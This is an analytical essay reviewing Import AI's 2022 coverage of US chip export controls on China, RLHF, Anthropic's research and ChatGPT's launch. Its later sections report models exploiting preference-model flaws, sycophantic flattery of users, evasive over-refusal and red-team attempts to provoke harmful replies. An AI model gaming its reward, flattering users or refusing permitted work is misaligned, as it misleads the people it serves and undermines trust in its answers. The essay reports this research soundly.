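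The foreign direct product rule extended US control to goods made abroad with American technology or software. Every advanced chip factory depends on such technology, so a Taiwanese manufacturer could no longer make a high-end AI chip for a Chinese designer without a licence. Twenty-eight Chinese organisations already on a US blacklist faced tighter limits on foreign-made products. American citizens, permanent residents and companies also needed a licence to support advanced chip factories in China, even if the equipment was not American.

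The limits on factory tools applied to plants making logic chips, which do the calculating, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. They also applied to plants making DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or below, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. Chinese companies that wanted to build their own tools lost access to American parts. Kendler said officials would consider applications from plants in China owned by US and allied companies case by case, and would deny the others by default.

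### A huge deal in three sentences

Issue 305 came out four days after the rule and does not mention it, although it has a full item on the White House's "AI Bill of Rights", a set of principles with no broad means of enforcement. *Import AI 306* (Clark, 2022), published on 17 October, does not mention the rule either. It covers a question-answering dataset, a physics simulator for language models, a video benchmark and the board game Diplomacy.

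Clark covered the rule in three sentences, as the first item of issue 307. He recommended Allen's analysis, called the sanctions "a huge deal" and told readers to expect a Chinese response. He gave several times as much space to a possible lawsuit over GitHub's programming assistant. Allen's analysis was a good recommendation, but readers of the newsletter alone would not have learned what the rule restricted, or that it still allowed sales of the A800.

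Clark summarized the controls as "designed to destroy China's burgeoning chip industry". Officials described a narrower purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to keep advanced computing out of weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance, and Kendler said the measures would have "the least possible impact on commercial activity". But she also said that the United States was no longer trying to stay a fixed distance ahead in key technologies and now sought "as large of a lead as possible", an aim that concerns the whole Chinese economy's access to advanced chips, not only the army's.

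Allen argued that the controls had to cover both military and civilian buyers in China if the US government could not tell them apart. In 2015 the Obama administration had barred Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies. China also has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which gives its armed forces access to commercial technology.

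Allen's description of the policy, "strangling with an intent to kill", was as violent as Clark's, but he was writing about segments of the industry. He thought Washington was trying to close the most advanced production lines of SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, and YMTC, which makes memory. China's share of world chip-making capacity had risen from 9% in 2011 to 16% in 2021, overwhelmingly in older kinds of chip that the rule largely left alone, and Allen worried that China would now try to use those chips to gain power over other countries. Clark's summary is accurate for advanced chips but overstates the effect on the rest of the industry.

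China responded, as Clark had predicted. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a legal note from Cambridge University Press, records that Xi Jinping complained to President Biden in November and that China opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization a month later. Chinese imports of chip-making equipment fell 40% in November. In 2023 China retaliated by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use.

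### What Chinese researchers trained on

Clark's other reporting that year contained useful evidence on whether American chips were really better, though he did not pull it together.

In issue 299, in August, Clark called GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University, the best openly available language model in the world. He reported that a local AI startup had donated about 400 A100s to train it. *GLM-130B* (2022), by Zeng and colleagues, gives a higher figure of 768 A100s, in 96 servers with eight each. The startup was Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which has since released GLM-5.

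Applicants for the weights had to promise not to "undermine China's national security and national unity" and accept that a court in Beijing would settle disputes. Clark quoted the application form in issue 300 and remarked that the wording left him little to add.

CodeGeeX, Tsinghua's programming model, showed that a Chinese group could train a respectable model without Nvidia. In issue 304 Clark noted that its developers had used 1,536 of Huawei's Ascend 910 processors, which he found "pretty interesting" given the new ban. But by the 6ND approximation, training CodeGeeX took only about 6.6 × 10²² operations, roughly a ninth of what Chinchilla took. GLM-130B, which Tsinghua trained on American chips with 400 billion tokens, took nearly five times as many operations as CodeGeeX.

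Even larger plans involved the Chinese state. In issue 288, in March, Clark described BaGuaLu, a system that researchers from Tsinghua, Alibaba and two research institutes had built on a Chinese supercomputer with Chinese processors. They trained a model with 1.93 trillion parameters and showed that the system could handle one with 174 trillion, though this test did not show that anyone had trained a useful model of that size. Like GLM-5, these models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their parameter counts exaggerate the computation involved.

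Two issues later, Clark called *A Roadmap for Big Model*, a position paper from the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a "statement of intent". He thought that if the academy built large models, it would spread them through China's research system instead of keeping them inside one company. Days after that issue, the Google researcher Nicholas Carlini showed that the paper contained passages copied from other people's work, and the academy apologised. The copying made the paper poor evidence of the academy's skill, though its ambition to build large models may have been real.

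Clark drew a lesson from BaGuaLu for the West, where a few private companies, including his own, held most of the knowledge of how to train models at this scale. He called this dangerous because the companies cared more about profit than national security and because universities were losing touch with the frontier.

Clark was right about the concentration, which has since increased. His contrast with China has held up less well, because China's best-known models now come from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Even Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua, is a commercial developer. The supercomputer projects that worried him did not produce the Chinese models that now compete with American ones.

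### Could China pool its computers?

In issue 311, in December, Clark raised a different way around the controls. The startup Together had produced GPT-JT, a 6-billion-parameter model, using assorted graphics processors connected over slow internet links. Clark wrote that losing the best chips would perhaps matter less if China could "aggregate compute across a country of more than a billion people".

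The difficulty is sending data between the machines. In the usual method, each machine holds a copy of the model, trains on different text and then shares the parameter changes it computed. For a model of 6 billion parameters, at two bytes each, every exchange is 12 gigabytes. An A100's links can carry this in a fiftieth of a second, while a one-gigabit internet connection needs about 96 seconds. Together's methods reduced the amount of data the machines had to send.

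Clark's headline said that a distributed team had trained the model, which overstated the achievement. Together had started from GPT-J, an existing model trained on about 400 billion tokens, and trained it on fewer than 4 billion more, so less than 1% of the training had happened over the internet. In issue 320, Clark himself called this fine-tuning, meaning extra training of a finished model. He reported in the same issue that Together had fine-tuned a larger chatbot at 93% of the speed of a data centre network, sending 1.95 terabytes of data where the ordinary method would have needed 172. He concluded that decentralised training would make AI harder to govern, because rules are easier to apply to one large site than to scattered computers.

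A later issue of Import AI reported that Nous Research had trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with far less communication and matched the results of ordinary training, a test that was not attempted with GPT-JT. Global Advisors' *Jack Clark on Exponential Growth in Decentralized AI Training* (2026) quotes Clark's figure that the compute used by decentralized training projects has grown by a factor of 600,000 since 2020. These projects started from almost nothing, though, and Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest were still about a thousand times smaller than frontier training runs.

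China's leading developers have not taken this approach. Pooling computers reduces the need for fast connections but still requires many chips, and a company that has the chips is better off putting them in one building.

### The A800 and its successors

The gap in the October rule stayed open for a year, until the Commerce Department dropped link speed as a threshold in October 2023 and kept the score of 4,800. It also limited computing power per unit of chip area, to stop designers from splitting a banned chip into smaller ones. It extended the licence requirement to overseas branches of companies headquartered in China, after Allen warned that these branches could buy chips abroad and smuggle them into China.

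| Nvidia chip | Score (TOPS × bits) | Link speed | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

The H800 mattered most because it was more than three times as fast as the A100 that had prompted the controls, and Nvidia could legally sell it in China for much of 2023. DeepSeek trained V3, the base of its R1 reasoning model, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, which shows that the slower links were a real handicap but that a good team could work around them.

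### Did the bets pay off?

The assumption that AI chips matter appears to have been right. Since 2022, American companies and the Chinese government have both treated computing power as a strategic resource. Clark's guess that officials expected powerful AI capabilities was also a good one. Models have gone from completing passages of code in 2022 to carrying out, in 2026, software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

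American chips are still better too, but that advantage gives the US less protection than it seemed to in 2022. Huawei connected 384 of its Ascend 910C chips into a single system, and the research firm SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that the system was faster than Nvidia's 72-chip equivalent but used about four times the power. A country with plenty of electricity can accept the higher power use. In January 2026 Z.ai released GLM-Image, an image generator it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware.

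The importance of chips does not prove that restricting them worked. The best argument that it did comes from Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch tracked, and China had 15%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important, since efficient engineers would do even more with more chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it benefits from the controls it was recommending.

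The think tank CNAS made the case more carefully. It estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. Controls therefore can't keep a particular ability from China for long, but a country stuck with older hardware falls further behind the newest models.

But Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months, so the gap hardly seems to be growing. SMIC kept up its advanced production, and by 2023 it was making 7-nanometre processors for Huawei's phones, a generation more advanced than the line Allen had expected the rule to shut down. Shell companies evaded the foreign direct product rule on a large scale. Allen reported in 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend components that ended up with Huawei. The critics of the original Nvidia order were at least partly right about the market.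 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share in China had fallen from 95% to zero, as Beijing told its companies to buy domestic chips.

The controls probably slowed Chinese developers, though nobody can say by how much, because most of the leaks happened while the rules were supposed to be in force. Washington has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a much stronger chip than the A100, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% cut for the government.

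The 2022 rule also restricted where chips could go but not who could rent them, so Chinese companies could still use Nvidia's best hardware in data centres abroad. *Compute and the Future of US-China Relations* (Welch and Schneider, February 2023) raised the question of controlling cloud computing. The Commerce Department asked for comments on remote use in October 2023 but did not restrict it then. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (Morrison Foerster, November 2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies.

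*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

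## Human feedback, Anthropic's early research and ChatGPT

A language model that has only learned to predict text is awkward to use, even if it was trained with a lot of compute. It may answer a question with three more, because questions on the web often come in lists. In issue 320, Clark asked two models for a short story about sentient clocks in the style of Jorge Luis Borges. Meta's OPT, with 175 billion parameters, produced a loop of sentences about being and not being a clock. OpenChatKit had only 20 billion parameters, but Together had trained it further on examples of instructions and suitable responses, and it wrote a decent opening about brass and copper clocks that were all very angry. Clark thought OPT could have written a much better story with some changes to the prompt, so the extra training mostly makes a model's abilities easier to use.

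OpenChatKit learned from examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn a language model into ChatGPT, adds people's judgements about which of several answers is better.

### How RLHF works

OpenAI's InstructGPT, announced in January 2022, set the pattern for training language models with human feedback. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the method. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The model then produced several answers to each new prompt, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst.

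People are too slow to grade the huge number of answers a model writes during training, so a second model learns to predict their choices. This preference model reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. The gap between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A gap of one point means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of two points means 88%. Developers adjust the preference model until it gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

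In the last step, the language model writes answers, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximise:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model as it was before this step. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the preference model only approximates human taste. A language model optimized too heavily for the preference model's score will produce answers that score well but that people dislike.

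OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Issues 282 to 290 of Import AI have no item on InstructGPT.

### Anthropic's assistant

Anthropic was working on the same method. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), including Clark, described a chat assistant built from models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers talked to a model that offered two replies at each turn, and picked the better one when testing for helpfulness. To test for harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic collected about 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 42,000 of harmfulness in the first round, then updated the models about once a week with fresh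 feedback.

Developers had worried that making a model safer would make it less capable. RLHF did make the smallest models worse at standard language tests, but it improved the larger ones on almost all of them.

The two goals conflicted, though. A model can avoid harm by refusing to engage, and some versions of the assistant overreacted to any mildly controversial question, such as by advising the user to seek professional help. The human judgements were also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

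Bai and colleagues tested whether the scores could be trusted by splitting the comparisons in half and training a preference model on each half. They trained the language model against one preference model and used the other as a check. Both scores increased at first, but later in training the score from the first preference model rose above the score from the second, a sign that the language model was exploiting flaws in the preference model it was trained against. They also found that the reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, so doubling the improvement in score took about four times as much divergence.

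In August, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, with Clark as the last author, reported a larger attempt to provoke Anthropic's models in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get harmful responses out of models of three sizes. Models trained with RLHF became harder to provoke as they got larger, while plain language models showed no such trend. At every size, the most resistant models generated many replies and gave the one that a preference model rated least harmful, but they often resisted by being evasive.

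*Constitutional AI*, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues posted in December, tried to fix the evasiveness. Clark was not an author. Anthropic explained in a summary memo that crowdworkers often reward evasive responses to unethical requests, so a model trained on their choices can become more harmless than helpful. The new method replaced people's judgements about harm with the model's own, guided by a short list of written principles.

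Constitutional AI has two stages. In the first, the model answers a provocative prompt, criticises its answer in light of a randomly drawn principle, and rewrites it, usually several times. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Anthropic trained a preference model on about 183,000 of these comparisons and some 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for ordinary reinforcement learning.

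Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than Anthropic's earlier one, and it tended to explain its objections instead of avoiding the question. The process still relied on people to judge helpfulness and on Anthropic's researchers to write the principles, which they admitted they had done in a fairly ad hoc way. But the principles were short enough to read, unlike the tens of thousands of choices made by crowdworkers. Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a written constitution, and published a much longer version in January 2026.

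### A model that agrees with you

In the last of Anthropic's 2022 papers, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues, including Clark, had language models write 154 sets of questions for testing language models. Crowdworkers checked samples and agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels.

One group of tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In each question, an invented user gave a short biography that revealed an opinion, then asked for the model's own view. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's opinion more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and about research on language processing.

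Clark wrote in issue 313 that "RHLF-trained models" (his spelling) tend to take extreme sycophantic positions, which is correct but incomplete. Perez and colleagues found about as much sycophancy in models that had received no RLHF, and it increased with model size. RLHF did not remove it, and the preference models gave sycophantic answers higher scores, so training rewarded the language model for continuing to flatter people.

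### What readers of Import AI were told

Clark also co-wrote an Anthropic policy paper that came out before the others. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that a developer can forecast how much a larger training run will reduce a model's overall error, but not which skills will appear. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. The predictable drop in error attracts investment in larger training runs, whose consequences are hard to plan for because the resulting skills can't be forecast.

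Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to all-or-nothing scoring applies to the addition test, but the policy argument still holds, because a company deciding whether to release a calculator cares whether the whole answer is correct. Ganguli and colleagues also had a language model predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. Although nobody had built the model for that task, it approached the accuracy of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, and showed similar racial bias.

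Import AI gave these papers very little space. Issues 282 to 289 have no item on *Predictability and Surprise*. Clark only linked to it in issue 294, in an item on Meta's OPT, as a recent paper in which he had written more about the competition behind such releases. Issues 290 to 299 have no item on the helpful and harmless assistant. *Constitutional AI* got no item in issues 313 or 314, the first two after it came out. *Model-Written Evaluations* appeared only among the inspirations for a story, where Clark credited it to Anthropic without mentioning that he was a co-author.

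Clark disclosed his affiliations inconsistently. In issue 286, he recommended an essay on AI consciousness by "My colleague, Amanda Askell" without naming their employer. In the same issue, he listed Anthropic among several new AI safety companies without mentioning that he worked there. He did name Anthropic as his day job in issue 292, in a note about his appointment to a US government advisory committee. In issue 293, he put a "Bias alert" on an item about the startup Adept because he had once worked with one of its founders at OpenAI. That was a clearer warning than he usually gave about Anthropic.

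Leaving out Anthropic's research kept the newsletter from becoming an advertisement, but readers missed some of the best public evidence on how RLHF worked and where it failed, from someone who had helped produce it.

### The ingredients, before the launch

In March (issue 288), Clark predicted that generative models combined with reinforcement learning, human preferences and the ability to look things up would give everyone on the planet a personal tutor. He added, "We should do it." In October (issue 305), he covered trlX, free software from CarperAI for training models of up to 20 billion parameters with reinforcement learning. He called such training very effective but difficult and buggy, and expected the software to let more people do it.

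Clark made his clearest statement about human feedback in issue 307, on 25 October, five weeks before ChatGPT's release. CarperAI planned to release a language model trained with human feedback and with Chinchilla's ratio of training data to model size. Clark called this a big deal because RLHF models were "way, way better than non-RLHF models for most tasks". He expected CarperAI's model to be by far the most capable language model on the open internet. He also warned that misuse would grow with capability, comparing a model with RLHF to a machine gun and one without it to a pistol.

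That warning is compatible with the red-teaming results, in which RLHF made large models harder to provoke. Anthropic had rewarded its models for refusing, while CarperAI was promising a model that followed instructions. Anyone with the weights can also train the refusals away, as several research groups showed cheaply in 2023. Clark's comparison suits an open release better than a service like ChatGPT, where the developer can keep adjusting the model.

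CarperAI's plan did not work out as announced. In April 2023 it worked with Stability AI to release StableVicuna, a version of Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned with human feedback, rather than a new model trained from scratch. By then, one of the private labs had released the most capable assistant available to the public.

### ChatGPT arrives

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It was a chat page connected to a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished its basic training early that year. OpenAI said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT with slightly different data. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, using suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT examples, had trainers rank alternative replies, and ran several rounds of reinforcement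 learning.

Little about ChatGPT's technique was new, and developers could already pay for similar models through OpenAI's programming interface. But ChatGPT was free, took earlier messages into account, and required no skill in writing prompts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a million users after five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

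Neither of Import AI's December issues has an item on ChatGPT's launch. Issue 311 lists "chatGPT" among the inspirations for a story set in 2034, in which people spit into a device to prove they are human before going online. Issue 312, of 13 December, mentions ChatGPT in an item about a website that had banned it. *Import AI 313* (Clark, 2023), dated 3 January, lists it and the sycophancy paper as inspirations for a story about patients who must talk to a robot until it declares them normal.

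Clark's stated habit of rarely covering OpenAI's releases is the best explanation. He had treated DALL-E 2 in the same way.

Clark often covered products, including text summaries in Google Docs and a funding round for the search engine You.com. In issue 287 he included an item on a new language model from the startup Cohere, even though the company had said very little about it. A preference for papers over products is therefore a weaker explanation, even though OpenAI published a blog post about ChatGPT and no paper.

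Working for a competitor may also have made Clark cautious. Anthropic had finished an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back from the public until March 2023. Praising ChatGPT would have promoted a rival, and criticising it would have looked self-interested. He may also have been less surprised than most people, because he already knew what such assistants could do. Both explanations are inferences from his position. Nothing in the issues confirms them, and his coverage of Cohere suggests that competition alone didn't keep a company out of the newsletter.

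Clark had told readers that this kind of model was far better than the ones they could use, but for whatever reason, he barely mentioned it when one became available to everyone.

### Flattery at scale

Sycophancy has been one of the more stubborn problems with RLHF. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found it in five leading assistants from several companies. They also showed that both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. Better optimisation can't fix this, because the model learns from judgements that already contain the error.

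The problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then its main model, made the model praise bad ideas and endorse users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The tests OpenAI relied on before the launch had produced good results, although some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

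Companies also have a commercial reason to tolerate some flattery. Cheng and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again. Clark's story about a machine that gradually makes everyone normal got the direction wrong, since real assistants have been more likely to reinforce whatever people already think.

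### Stack Overflow and the common river

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned ChatGPT's answers five days after the launch. Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT* quoted the policy, under which users who posted such answers would face sanctions even if the answers were otherwise acceptable. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 312*, quoted the administrators as saying that too few of the answers were correct and that spotting the errors often took some expertise. Users had posted thousands of them, and the volunteers who checked quality couldn't keep up.

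Clark described this as a tragedy of the commons. A new tool makes low-grade material easy to produce, and people dump it into a shared resource, like "mine tailings into the common digital river". He thought this was an awkward phase and that in a few years such systems might be better than humans, with "wild implications".

The ban was supposed to be temporary, but Stack Overflow (2022) kept it and extended it to other generative AI. In 2023 the company told its volunteer moderators to stop removing answers merely because they looked machine-written, since too many accusations were wrong, and many moderators went on strike for about two months. Clark had anticipated the difficulty of enforcing such bans in issue 314, when a machine learning conference banned papers written by language models. He complained that the rule was basically unenforceable and would let people accuse authors they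 disliked.

Falling activity hurt Stack Overflow more than pollution did. In *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen about 25% relative to the others. Good posts declined as well as poor ones, so ChatGPT was replacing more than trivial questions. Stack Overflow had already been declining, and many users blamed its strict moderation, but the decline became much steeper after the launch. By late 2025 the site was getting a few thousand new questions a month, down from roughly 100,000 before the launch.

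Clark had also described this danger in issue 307, where he worried that GitHub's programming assistant could "starve the commons" by removing people's reasons to contribute, as well as poison them with poor code. His December item about Stack Overflow discussed only the poor code. Contributions fell because of the improvement he was predicting, since programmers had less reason to ask strangers once a model's answers were good enough. Newer models still need fresh human explanations of new software, and in 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay Stack Overflow for access to its archive.
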